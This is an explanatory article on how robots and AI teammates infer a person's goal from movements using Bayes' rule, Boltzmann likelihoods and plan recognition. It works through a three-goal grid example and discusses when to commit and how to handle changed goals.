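# How an AI teammate infers a person's goal from their movements and decides when to act on it

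## The problem, the terms and a worked example

Goal inference is the task of estimating what a person is trying to do from what they have done so far. Robots and software agents need it when they work with people who do not state each intention, for instance on an assembly line, in a hospital ward, or when someone with limited movement steers a robot arm with a joystick. Computer scientists also call the problem plan recognition, goal recognition or intent recognition.

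*A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Mirsky, Macke and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a small simulated workshop. A worker walks across a grid to one of several workstations, each of which needs a different tool. A second agent, the fetcher, has to bring the right tool from a toolbox that holds all of them. The fetcher can carry only one tool at a time, and nobody tells it at the start where the worker is going.

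In the layout that Mirsky and colleagues analyse, the fetcher reaches the toolbox after six steps, but a worker heading for station 1 can take nine steps that fit station 2 equally well. The fetcher must then either wait at the toolbox until the destination is certain or pick up a tool that may be the wrong one. In *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Macke, Mirsky and Stone (2021) calculated how long such ambiguity lasts on another grid, where two goals lie four columns east of the walker, one a single row to the north and the other three rows to the south. If the walker picks at random among the shortest routes, the first step that fits only one goal comes on average at step three for the nearer goal and step two for the farther one. At the latest it comes at step five, which is the last step of the trip to the nearer goal.

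Those walkers are simulated and take no unnecessary steps. People hesitate, take detours and change their minds, so the probability of a goal can approach one without reaching it. An AI that waited for certainty would not start helping until the person had about reached the goal.

The AI teammate should often ask the person about their goal, but questions take time and can be distracting. In the workshop simulation, each question uses one turn for the agent that asks and one for the agent that answers. Mirsky and colleagues have in mind a robot that fetches instruments for a physician, who will put up with an occasional question but would rather not be distracted. Asking is also unnecessary when the worker is heading for station 3, because the route reveals this within five steps, before the fetcher has to choose a tool. In 100 random layouts with 400 stations each, where trips took about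 65 steps, a fetcher that held its questions until it reached the toolbox needed on average 3.65 more steps than one that knew the goal from the start. The best strategy that ignored this timing needed 7.25 more steps than the fetcher that knew the goal.

Real conversations are messier than one question and one truthful answer. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who tells a kitchen robot that they want oatmeal. The robot still does not know whether to use milk or water, which toppings to get out, or in what order to work, and each follow-up question makes more work for the person. Some people cannot easily speak, and others are already talking to someone else. Watching what the person does is therefore worth the effort even when the robot can ask.

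### A grid with three goals

In this example, a person and an AI are on a grid with no walls. Positions are written as (x,y), where x is the number of squares east and y is the number of squares north. The person starts at (6,4) and the AI at (6,1). The person is going to one of three places: A at (0,8), in the north-west; B at (12,8), in the north-east; or C at (6,0), due south. At each step the person moves one square north, south, east or west and cannot stand still. The AI helps by getting to the same place, and the two can share a square.

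The person's first move changes the length of the remaining trip like this:

| First move | Steps left to A | Steps left to B | Steps left to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| North | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| South | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| East | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| West | 9 | 11 | 5 |

A move north brings the person equally closer to A and B and takes them away from C. They can move north four times, to (6,8), and still be on a shortest route to both A and B. The fifth step then has to go west for one and east for the other, and it leaves the person five steps from the goal. The AI starts 13 steps from both A and B.

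Some mistakes also delay the AI more than others. If it walks to A and the person turns up at B, the AI has to walk another 12 steps to reach B. A mistaken trip to C takes two steps, one there and one back.

### Bayes' rule and the basic terms

The *goal set* is the list of goals that the AI considers possible for the person, here A, B and C. The AI's *belief* is the set of probabilities it currently assigns to those goals, which always sum to one. The term is technical and implies nothing about what, if anything, the AI thinks. The *prior* is the belief before the person moves, which in the example gives each goal a probability of one third.

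The *likelihood* of a movement is the probability that the person would make it if they had a given goal. It is easy to confuse with the probability of the goal itself. "How likely is a step north, if the person wants C?" is a question about how people walk. "How likely is C, now that the person has stepped north?" is the one the AI needs answered. Bayes' rule gets from the first to the second. In words: multiply each goal's probability by the likelihood of the observed movement under that goal, then divide all the results by their total so that they again sum to one. In symbols, with *b* for the belief and *m* for the movement:

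new b(A) = P(m | A) × b(A) ÷ [ P(m | A) × b(A) + P(m | B) × b(B) + P(m | C) × b(C) ]

and likewise for B and C. P(m | A) reads "the probability of m, given A". After the next movement the AI applies the rule again, with the new belief in place of the old one.

Suppose that the person makes each wasteful move with probability 0.1, and that the moves that shorten the trip share the remaining probability equally. (Working systems compute likelihoods from a formula that includes a setting for how reliably people choose efficient moves.) North and west shorten the trip to A, so each has a likelihood of 0.4 if A is the goal. North and east shorten the trip to B, so each has a likelihood of 0.4 if B is the goal. Only south shortens the trip to C, so if C is the goal, south has a likelihood of 0.7 and north has 0.1.

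The person steps north. The three products are 0.4 × ⅓, 0.4 × ⅓ and 0.1 × ⅓, and dividing each by their total gives a belief of 0.44 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.11 for C. A second step north changes these beliefs to 0.485, 0.485 and 0.03. After four steps north, A and B are at 0.499 each and C is at 0.002. The AI has nearly ruled out C but has learned nothing about whether the goal is A or B.

This is easier to see in *odds*, the probability of one goal divided by the probability of another. Bayes' rule takes a very simple form here, because the total cancels out:

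new odds of A to C = old odds of A to C × P(m | A) ÷ P(m | C)

Each step north multiplies the odds of A to C by four, so they go from 1 to 4, 16, 64 and 256. The odds of A to B don't change, because each step multiplies them by one. Movements that are equally likely under two goals never change the odds between those goals, however many the AI observes.

The inference described so far does not determine how the AI acts. A *commitment* is a hard-to-undo action that serves one goal, such as walking six squares west or, in the workshop, carrying off one tool and leaving the rest. Because the AI can revise its beliefs at every step far more easily than it can undo a commitment, the most probable goal at a given moment is not necessarily the one to act on.

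### Where the method comes from

Early work on plan recognition in AI relied on logic. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson in 1977, and Henry Kautz and James Allen in 1986, represented activities as hierarchies of goals and sub-tasks, and programs in this tradition tested whether the observed actions were necessary or sufficient for a goal. A logical recogniser keeps every goal that is consistent with what it has observed, but it cannot express that C, though still possible, is only a quarter as likely as A. Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman added probabilities in 1991. According to *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), the probabilistic systems either took the likelihoods as given or estimated them from large sets of recorded behaviour. Such likelihoods go out of date when the environment changes, for example when someone moves a wall.

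In *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), the same three cognitive scientists, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, had already proposed a way round this. They started with a model of planning that predicts which moves an approximately rational person would make, given a goal and a map. The model gives the likelihood of a person's moves under each possible goal, even in a new layout, and Bayes' rule uses those likelihoods to infer the goal from the moves. They called this inverse planning. The model deliberately allows for some inefficient moves, because people tend to move efficiently but don't always. They also argued that people can't infer goals by deduction alone, because too many combinations of beliefs and desires fit any stretch of behaviour. In a small experiment, sixteen people watched a cartoon mouse run to a piece of cheese, in one condition always through the same unmarked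 spot. After one run, the viewers expected a direct route next time. With each further run, they grew more confident that the mouse would go through the spot again, a gradual shift that Bayes' rule predicts.

The 2009 study was a stricter test, and its layout resembles the grid above. Sixteen participants watched a dot move across a 17 by 9 grid with three marked goals and a wall in the way. The animation paused at chosen points, and participants rated how likely each goal was. While the dot was rounding a solid wall, on a route that suited A and B about equally, they gave the two similar ratings. Once the dot was one step past the wall, the ratings clearly favoured one goal. If the wall had a gap and the dot went round anyway, ratings for B fell early, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

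The best model in the study, which allowed the dot to change its goal now and then, correlated with the average human ratings at 0.97, compared with 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal. This is strong support for inverse planning as a description of how people judge such scenes, with two reservations. First, a crude rule based only on the latest move scored 0.96, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the models differed on only a small number of trials. Second, the study measured agreement with human onlookers, whose mistakes a model could share, so a robot designer can't tell from the result how often the inferred goal will be right.

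Roboticists adopted the Bayesian method nonetheless. *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis, 2023) reviewed the field and found that robots commonly infer goals with Bayes' rule or with closely related models that include the person's hidden goal in the robot's own planning. The main alternative is to train a neural network to predict goals directly from observations. Neural networks need fewer explicit assumptions, but they are hard to interpret and need a lot of data about people, which is hard to collect. Bayesian methods need little computation and are easy to inspect, but they depend heavily on the prior and on the researcher's model of behaviour.

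Hoffman and colleagues criticize the work they review as narrow. Systems of the 1990s, built around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, were designed to represent long-term plans with conditions attached. Most current systems treat a person's intention as a choice from a short list of goals, positions or strategies, and predict only the next action or so. The review also found no agreed benchmark for whether an inference was correct. Researchers usually report how well the joint task went, but a team can also finish quickly because of a lucky guess.

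Work from 2026 still uses the same update. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) applies it to people steering a cursor, with equal priors and a model of the person tuned on 1,968 recorded trajectories. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot partner, built on a large language model, that starts with a probability of 0.25 for each of four goals. In a pilot with human participants, the average probability of the true goal rose after each update, though each task allowed only two updates. Ghose and colleagues, whose robot helps to cook any of 30 recipes, also use equal priors and Bayes' rule. They object to passive watching because recipes can share early steps. Pancakes and muffins both begin with mixing batter, so a robot that only observes may stay unsure for much of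 the job.

The rule is settled, but whoever builds the AI in the grid still has four decisions to make. The first is how to update, meaning what likelihood to give each movement under each goal. The second is how low to let a goal's probability fall, since C is at 0.002 after four steps north but the person may still turn round. The third is when to commit, with 13 steps to walk and the person already on the way. The fourth is what the AI should do in a tie, as when A and B are at 0.499 each and another step north would not favour either.

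## How one movement changes the probabilities

The grid example has so far used hand-picked likelihoods, such as 0.4 for a step north by someone heading for A. A working system needs a rule for calculating these numbers for any map, position and goal. The usual rule is the Boltzmann model, also called softmax, in which the probability of a move grows exponentially with the progress it makes toward the goal.

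### The Boltzmann likelihood

The model starts from a rule in mathematical psychology, Luce's choice axiom. Each option gets a positive number for its desirability, and the probability of choosing an option is its number divided by the total for all options. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, get from there to the Boltzmann model by letting desirability grow exponentially with reward. For a person walking to a goal, the reward of a move is its progress, meaning the number of squares by which it shortens the rest of the trip. In the grid this is always +1 or −1. The likelihood of a move *m*, if the person wants A, is then

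P(m | A) = exp(β × progress of m towards A) ÷ [ the same expression added up over all four moves ]

exp(x) means e to the power x, where e is about 2.718. The *rationality parameter* β expresses how reliably the designer expects the person to choose efficient moves. Each extra square of progress multiplies a move's weight by exp(β).

*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) takes a theoretical argument for the exponential form from work by Ortega and Braun. If an agent starts out indifferent between its options and can put only limited effort into finding the best one, its best policy is a Boltzmann policy, where β reflects how much effort is available.

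Systems differ in how they measure progress. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) uses the distance between the person and each possible task. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses the A* search algorithm to find the most efficient way of finishing the task after each possible action. This method also works when walls are in the way. Some papers, including *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), write the formula with a temperature instead of β. A high temperature means a low β.

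The value of β determines how much the AI learns from one step north:

| β | Likelihood of north if the goal is A or B | Likelihood of north if the goal is C | Belief in C after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.440 | 0.096 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 0.491 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Infinite | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

When β is zero, all four moves are equally likely whatever the goal, so the AI learns nothing from the person's movements. When β is one, an efficient move is e², or about 7.39, times as likely as a wasteful one. As β approaches infinity, the probability of a wasteful move approaches zero, and a single step north permanently rules out C unless the designer sets a minimum probability for it. A β of one has no special meaning, because the value depends on the unit of distance. If the grid counted half-squares, a β of 0.5 would describe the same person. A β that is too high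 for the actual person makes the AI overconfident.

### The grid with β = 1

From the start at (6,4), a step north or west brings the person one square closer to A and has a weight of e, or 2.718. A step south or east takes them one square further away and has a weight of 1/e, or 0.368. The four weights add up to 6.172, so a step north has a likelihood of 2.718 ÷ 6.172 = 0.440 if the goal is A. By symmetry, the likelihood is also 0.440 if the goal is B. Only a step south leads towards C, so the weights for C add up to 2.718 + 3 × 0.368 = 3.822, and a step north has a likelihood of 0.368 ÷ 3.822 = 0.096.

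With equal priors, Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into a belief of 0.451 for A, 0.451 for B and 0.099 for C. Each further step north multiplies the odds of A to C by 4.58. After four steps, the odds are about 438 to 1, and the belief is 0.499 for A, 0.499 for B and 0.001 for C.

If the person now steps west from (6,8), A becomes more likely than B. That step has a likelihood of 0.711 if the goal is A, because it is the only efficient move towards A from there, and 0.096 if the goal is B, because it is wasteful. The odds of A to B rise from 1 to e² = 7.39, so the probability of A is now 0.881 and that of B is 0.119. A second step west raises the odds to 54.6 and the probability of A to 0.982.

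The prior still matters at this stage. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine* makes a goal's prior inversely proportional to its distance, assuming that people more often choose nearby goals. In the grid, that prior would be 0.222 each for A and B and 0.556 for C. After one step north, C's probability would still be 0.215, about twice what it would be with equal priors.

The likelihood of an efficient move also depends on how many other efficient moves there are. Someone heading for A can start efficiently by going north or west, each with probability 0.440, while someone heading for C has only one efficient move, south, and makes it with probability 0.711. A step south is therefore stronger evidence for C than a step north is for A. It multiplies the odds of C to A by 11.9 and raises the probability of C to 0.856.

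The same effect can separate goals even when a move brings the person closer to each by the same distance. Suppose there is a fourth place, D, at (6,10), straight ahead of the person. A step north brings them one square closer to both A and D, but its likelihood is 0.440 if the goal is A and 0.711 if it is D. Each step north multiplies the odds of D to A by 1.61, and after four steps D is 6.8 times as likely as A. The odds shift toward D because a person going to A could have turned west at any of those steps.

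### Comparing whole plans

Many tasks have no map on which to measure progress, for instance stacking blocks or delivering parcels. Computer scientists have long had programs called planners that find a cheap sequence of actions for such tasks. In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, worked out how to get a likelihood from an ordinary planner by running it twice for each goal. The first run finds the cheapest plan for the goal that includes the observed actions. The second finds the cheapest plan that does not include them all. Subtracting the second cost from the first gives the cost difference, written Δ, and the likelihood of the observations is

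P(observations | goal) = 1 ÷ [ 1 + exp(β × Δ) ]

If the observed actions are a detour, Δ is positive and the likelihood is below one half. If avoiding them would be the detour, Δ is negative and the likelihood is above one half.

Take the first step north again. The cheapest trip to A costs 10 steps with that step and 10 without it, so Δ is 0 and the likelihood is 0.5. The cheapest trip to C costs 6 with it and 4 without, so Δ is 2 and the likelihood is 0.119. The resulting beliefs are close to those from the step-by-step formula:

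| Observed so far | Step by step (A, B, C) | Cost difference (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| One step north | 0.451, 0.451, 0.099 | 0.447, 0.447, 0.107 |
| Four steps north | 0.499, 0.499, 0.001 | 0.500, 0.500, below 0.001 |
| Four steps north, one west | 0.881, 0.119, below 0.001 | 0.807, 0.192, below 0.001 |

An earlier version of the method, from 2009, kept only the goals for which the observed actions fitted a perfect plan. Ramírez and Geffner show why this was too strict, using the example of a walker who takes a roundabout route to one of six places on an 11 by 11 grid. The route fits no shortest path to any of them, so the old method would have ruled them all out. The new method ranks the six places, favouring three wrong ones for the first three steps and two wrong ones after step 7, and settles on the right one after step 11.

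Ramírez and Geffner also tested the method on six kinds of task. In one, the goal was to spell one of 20 words with lettered blocks. With a planner that always finds an optimal plan, the method always ranked the true word first or joint first, but when it was given only a tenth of the actions, an average of six words tied for first place. Each problem took 20 to 35 minutes. A faster planner that stops at the first plan it finds took 53 seconds, but the true word ranked first or joint first in only 73% of problems, even when the method was given every action.

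### Start and current position

Running a planner twice per goal after every step is slow for an AI that has to keep up with a person. In 2017, Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, proved that for someone moving across a map, most of this work is unnecessary. To rank the goals it is enough to compute, for each goal,

cost from the current position to the goal − cost from the start to the goal

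The goal with the lowest result is the most probable. After one step north, the result is 9 − 10 = −1 for both A and B, and 5 − 4 = +1 for C. After four steps north and one west, the results are −5 for A, −3 for B and +5 for C.

The shortest trip to a goal through all the observed positions consists of the part already walked and the part that remains. The part already walked has the same length whatever the goal, so the route taken doesn't affect the comparison between goals. The step-by-step Boltzmann formula is also nearly independent of the route. When the AI multiplies the weights of successive moves, the progress from each move adds up to the starting distance to the goal minus the current distance. Only the totals that the formula divides by still depend on the route.

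The ranking can differ from Ramírez and Geffner's only when the observed steps lie on a shortest path to several goals and on every shortest path to at least one of those goals. D, straight ahead of the person, is such a goal. Masters and Sardina rebuilt a layout like this with three goals. The original formula gave the goal straight ahead a probability of 0.342 and the others 0.329 each, while the shorter formula gave all three 0.333. This case never came up by chance in the problems they generated from video-game maps and room layouts.

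In the room layouts, the original formula took four to twelve times as long as a version that drops only the second planner run. But the guarantee covers only the order of the goals, not their probabilities. In the same layouts, the two-position formula gave exactly the original probabilities in only 24 to 37% of problems. Where they differed, the average gap ranged from 0.02 to 0.34, depending on which observations were available. An AI that commits to a goal when its probability reaches a threshold needs accurate probabilities as well as the correct order.

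Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, added a way to find out in advance where each goal will lead the ranking. For two goals, the radius around A within which A is certain to be ahead of B is

[ distance from A to B + distance from start to A − distance from start to B ] ÷ 2

In the grid this is (12 + 10 − 10) ÷ 2 = 6. The same calculation for A and C gives 10, so the smaller number, 6, sets the limit. A is therefore the most probable goal for anyone less than six squares from it, whatever route they took. At (6,8), which is exactly six squares from A, A and B are still tied. An AI can work out these zones before the person moves.

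The two-position formula ignores everything between the starting position and the current one. Masters and Sardina give the example of an airport, where a passenger who has zigzagged between many gates gets the same ranking of goals as one who walked straight to the same spot. If the person in the grid steps west and then straight back to (6,4), the two-position formula returns to equal probabilities. The step-by-step formula gives 0.277, 0.277 and 0.447, but these unequal probabilities are hardly evidence that it recognizes wandering. They differ because one particular wasteful move has a likelihood of 0.096 when there is a single efficient alternative and 0.060 when there are two.

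Ignoring the route also makes the person's next movements harder to predict. Masters and Sardina describe a traveller from Melbourne who reaches a town on the coast road. The formula correctly picks Sydney over Adelaide as the destination, but it then predicts the fastest inland route from the town, although the traveller is evidently taking the scenic coastal one. An AI trying to meet the traveller on the way would therefore wait in the wrong place.

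Outside pure navigation, position may not be enough even to rank the goals. In another of their examples, a person in a kitchen with only one glass drops it and then takes milk from the fridge. An observer who knows only that the person took milk would consider a glass of milk as likely as a cup of tea. Past actions matter whenever they change something that the current observation doesn't show.

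### Several routes to one goal

The cost difference depends only on the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that this is an approximation. If a goal has four plans of equal cost and only one fits the observations, their formula gives the observations a probability of one half, when it should be one quarter. Masters and Sardina constructed a map where one goal has two shortest paths and another has 3,003, and the formula does not distinguish between the two goals.

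*Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) sets out the full calculation, which adds up the probabilities of all the plans that fit. In the grid, 210 shortest routes lead from the start to A, and one of them begins with four steps north. Only one shortest route leads to D. If people chose at random among the shortest routes, four steps north would make D 210 times as likely as A. The step-by-step formula makes D 6.8 times as likely, and the cost-difference rule makes it 1.76 times as likely. All three rules assume that the person prefers efficient routes, but the largest result is more than 100 times the smallest.

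Bobu and colleagues tested how people choose between paths by showing 77 people a drawing of a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group could pass it on the left or on the right by equally long paths, and 47.5% chose the left. A second group had the same left path and three very similar paths on the right. A Boltzmann model that treats each path as a separate option predicts that the left share will fall to 23%, but it fell only to 41%. Bobu and colleagues' own model, which gives similar paths less weight, predicted 47.5%, which was not significantly different from the result. People in this study seem to have chosen mainly between left and right, so counting all 210 routes probably exaggerates the evidence for D. However, they picked from drawn paths in a browser rather than walking.

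For a similar reason, *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses two Boltzmann distributions, one for the person's choice of an overall plan, such as which region to go through, and one for how well they carry it out. The model can then represent someone who chooses a poor plan but carries it out well, or the reverse.

People also plan only part of the way ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who plans for a limited time, acts on the result and then plans again. The observer keeps a set of plans the person may be following and extends them as it sees new actions. This approach inferred goals more accurately than the other methods tested, including when the person ran into a dead end and had to turn back.

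### Habits and hesitation

All of these likelihoods treat a departure from the efficient route as random error, but many departures are habits. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of a person who can reach the grocery store in the same time by going north and then east, or east and then north. They always go north first because that route passes through a park. Their office is to the south-east. If they walk east one day, an AI that assumes only efficiency would consider the store and the office equally likely, but one that knows the habit should favour the office.

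GRAIL learns such habits from recordings. It trains a separate model for each goal to predict what the person does next, then checks which model's predictions are closest to the observed actions. Elhadad and colleagues compared it with a method that learns efficient behaviour through trial and error. They measured both by F₁ score, which is 1 when a method identifies every goal correctly. In a simulated version of the park example with two goals, GRAIL scored 1 after seeing 20 to 40% of the route, while the other method scored between 0.3 and 0.5. When the simulated walker made pointless turns on the way to one of six goals, GRAIL's three variants scored 0.42 to 0.47 after a tenth of the route, and the other method scored 0.31. When the walker was perfectly efficient and there were two or four goals, the other method was slightly better after a tenth of the route.

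GRAIL needed only seven recordings per goal in the grid tests, but the researchers programmed the habits themselves and used the same ones in training and in the test. GRAIL also outputs a score for each goal rather than a calibrated probability, so a designer could not use the score directly in Bayes' rule.

How long a person pauses before acting may also be evidence of their goal. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, multiply the likelihood of the person's actions by the likelihood of the time they spent thinking beforehand. They recruited 100 people to solve puzzles from the box-pushing game Sokoban and then judge which of two goals another player was pursuing. The participants themselves paused for an average of 2.8 seconds when the goal was easy and 7.8 seconds when it was hard, so thinking time does carry information.

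As observers, participants made limited use of pause length. In puzzles where one goal was easy, they gave that goal a probability of 0.69 before any move, 0.86 after a move that followed a short pause, and 0.75 after the same move following a long pause. An informative action could change their judgement much more, moving the average from 0.56 to either 0.81 or 0.24. Zhang and colleagues also expected a long pause to suggest a goal with two competing routes, as A and B have in the grid. Here the pause made almost no difference. Participants gave the other goal 0.56 after a long pause and 0.58 after a short one.

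Adding timing to the model did not improve its overall match with human judgements, though it helped in the puzzles with an easy goal. A likelihood based on a player who plans while moving matched those judgements far better than Ramírez and Geffner's likelihood did. Like the experiments by Baker and colleagues, this study measured what observers believe, so a robot might still be able to infer more from pauses than people do.

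### Language models as a source of likelihoods

A Boltzmann likelihood requires solving a separate planning problem for each candidate goal, which becomes impractical in complicated tasks. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, the 2026 pilot with four candidate goals, uses a language model instead. A person and a robot arm build a small structure from nine pieces, and each has seen only a flat picture of it from their own side. The model predicts what the person would do for each picture they might have. In a second request, it compares these predictions with what the person has done, and the resulting compatibility values replace the likelihoods in Bayes' rule.

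In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, five graduate students worked with a robot under three conditions. They finished in 5.2 steps on average when the robot inferred their goals, and in 6.4 when it used the same language model without goal inference. In the third condition, the robot followed a policy that two simulated agents had learned by practising together. Those trials lasted 10.2 steps, but four of the five participants gave up in frustration. Average trust was 68.6 before the experiment, 84.9 after the condition with goal inference, 81.1 after the one without it, and 57.1 after the third.

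Only the difference between 5.2 and 6.4 steps bears on goal inference, and with five participants it could easily be due to chance. No condition used a Boltzmann likelihood, so the pilot also can't show whether the language model's numbers are better or worse than calculated ones.

Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether language models update on evidence. They gave four models a description of a task, the possible goals and some of the observed actions, and asked for a probability for each goal. For comparison they used a method based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those in first place. The percentages of correct answers for three of the models were:

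| Share of actions observed | Landmark method | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8 | 67.3 | 44.3 | 47.3 |
| 50% | 69.0 | 76.7 | 36.4 | 45.5 |
| 100% | 98.8 | 96.9 | 44.8 | 78.5 |

GPT-4o did no better with all the actions than with a tenth of them, so it was in effect reporting a prior. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, improved as they saw more actions. GPT-OSS-20B's high early score is less impressive because, with 10% of the actions, it tied almost five goals for first place on average, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. The fourth model, Qwen 3.5-9B, failed at nearly everything except the simplest task. The prompt asked for the probabilities before the explanation, so the written reasoning could not help the models reach their answers. A designer who wants to use a language model in this role should check that its probabilities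 change in response to the person's movements.

### Tests with one planner's plans

Researchers usually test goal recognition on standard collections of problems where a planning program generated the observed actions. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) argue that these collections are biased towards the plans such programs tend to produce and do not cover the different ways of reaching the same goal. They generated five plans for each goal and tested the landmark method on all of them. In one problem with blocks, the method recognised the goal from only one of the five plans.

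Their measure of this weakness, the Version Coverage Score, is the share of a goal's different plans from which a method recognises the goal. They set a minimum for this score and calculated how often the method's selected goals were correct by that standard. When the method saw 10% of the actions, 57% were correct if success on one of the five plans was enough, and 13% if the method had to succeed on all five. With half the actions, the figures were 90% and 54%, and with all of them, 95% and 93%. Part of the drop comes from the stricter standard, since a method that is right half the time on each plan independently would get all five right only 3% of the time. Even so, when observations are few, a good result on one plan is clearly weak evidence of good results on the others. The language-model comparison by Gusmão and colleagues used one of the collections that Abdelwahed and colleagues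 criticize.

The grid has the same problem on a small scale. If a person going to A starts with a step west, the AI immediately gives A a probability of 0.74, but if they start with four steps north, A stays tied with B until the fifth step. Both routes are ten steps long, and a test that included only the first route would make the AI look much quicker at recognising A than it is.

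## Keeping contradicted goals possible, and following a change of goal

People often make moves that seem to rule out the goal they are pursuing. They step round obstacles, take wrong turns, and sometimes switch goals halfway. An AI that updates its belief about the person's goal after every movement can correct that belief in all these cases, if it never lets the probability of any goal reach zero.

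### Why a probability of zero is permanent

Suppose there is a trolley at (6,3), directly south of the person in the grid, and the AI's map doesn't show it. The person is going to C, so they step east to (7,4) to get round the trolley and then walk south. Suppose also that the AI uses an infinite β, which amounts to assuming that people never waste a step. On the AI's map, someone going to C would step south, so the step east has a likelihood of zero under C. Bayes' rule multiplies C's old probability by that likelihood, which makes it zero. Every later movement multiplies that zero by another likelihood, so C's probability stays at zero even if the person walks all the way there.

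In this example the AI fails before that point. The step east also rules out A, which leaves B with a probability of one. The next step, south, is wasteful for someone going to B, so all three products are zero and the AI has to divide zero by zero to apply Bayes' rule.

The advice that follows from this is never to assign a probability of exactly zero or one to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. The statistician Dennis Lindley named this Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The rule applies only to goals on the AI's list, because a goal that the designer left out has no probability to preserve. Omitted goals are a separate problem.

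With β = 1, the same detour does little harm. The step east lowers C from 0.33 to 0.16 and raises B to 0.74. The first step south raises C to 0.59, and the second raises it to 0.91.

### Noise, a floor and a switching rate

A finite β is the most common way to follow Cromwell's rule. It gives every movement some chance of occurring under every goal, so no goal's probability reaches zero. But a probability can still fall arbitrarily close to zero.

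A movement is a *revealing step* if its likelihood differs between the goals still in contention. If A and B are the only goals and β = 1, a step towards one and away from the other typically multiplies the odds in favour of the goal it approaches by 7.39. Starting from even odds, ten such steps towards A leave B at odds of about 1 to 485 million. It then takes ten steps towards B to get back to even odds, and twelve to bring the probability of B above 0.9. This slow recovery is reasonable if the person has had the same goal throughout, because hardly anyone takes ten wrong steps by accident. But if they were going to A and changed their mind, the first ten steps are no longer evidence of where they are going.

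A *floor* is a minimum probability that every goal keeps. After each update, the AI raises any goal that has fallen below the floor and takes the difference from the others. With a floor of 0.01, B's probability passes 0.9 after four revealing steps, however long the person walked towards A before. It goes from 0.01 to 0.07, 0.36, 0.80 and 0.97. With a floor of one in a million, passing 0.9 takes nine steps, because B's probability is still 0.899 after eight.

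A *switching rate*, α, is an assumption about the person: at each step, there is a probability α that they pick a goal afresh, with all n goals equally likely. Before applying Bayes' rule to the next movement, the AI mixes its belief with a uniform one:

b′(g) = (1 − α) × b(g) + α ÷ n

With two goals and α = 0.05, this raises the probability of even a nearly eliminated goal to at least 0.025 before the next movement. If the person takes a long series of revealing steps towards A, the probability of B settles at about 0.004 after each step. Three steps towards B then raise it above 0.9.

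A person who picks a goal again may pick the one they already had, so the chance of an actual change is α × (n − 1) ÷ n. With three goals and α = 0.05, this is 0.033 per step, or a 29% chance of at least one change in a ten-step trip. A designer who knows roughly how often people change their minds can estimate α from that rate.

### A person who turns round

Suppose the person in the grid walks four steps north and five west to (1,8), one step from A, then decides to go to B instead and walks back east. The table compares an AI that assumes a fixed goal with one that uses α = 0.05. Both use β = 1.

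| Steps back east | Fixed goal (A, B) | α = 0.05 (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.999, below 0.001 | 0.996, 0.003, 0.002 |
| 1 | above 0.999, below 0.001 | 0.81, 0.12, 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.998, 0.002 | 0.37, 0.45, 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.982, 0.018 | 0.08, 0.73, 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.881, 0.119 | 0.02, 0.84, 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.500, 0.500 | below 0.01, 0.89, 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.119, 0.881 | below 0.01, 0.98, 0.02 |

After three steps back, the AI that assumes a fixed goal still gives A a probability of 0.98, although the person is clearly walking away from it. The AI with a switching rate already rates B the most likely goal after two steps. However, its probability for B doesn't pass 0.9 until the sixth step, only one step earlier than with a fixed goal. Someone at (1,8) who has given up on A might be going to either B or C, and walking east brings them closer to both until they reach (6,8). The switching rate therefore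 helps the AI drop the old goal quickly, but the AI still can't identify the new one until the person's movements distinguish B from C.

### What the remedies cost

A floor limits how confident the AI can become. With n goals and a floor of f, the leading goal's probability can't exceed 1 − (n − 1) × f. In the grid, a floor of 0.05 keeps every goal at or below 0.90, so an AI that needs a probability of 0.95 to commit would never do so. The limit gets tighter as the list of goals grows. A robot with 30 possible recipes and a floor of 0.01 could never give any recipe a probability above 0.71. The designer therefore has to choose the floor and the threshold for committing together.

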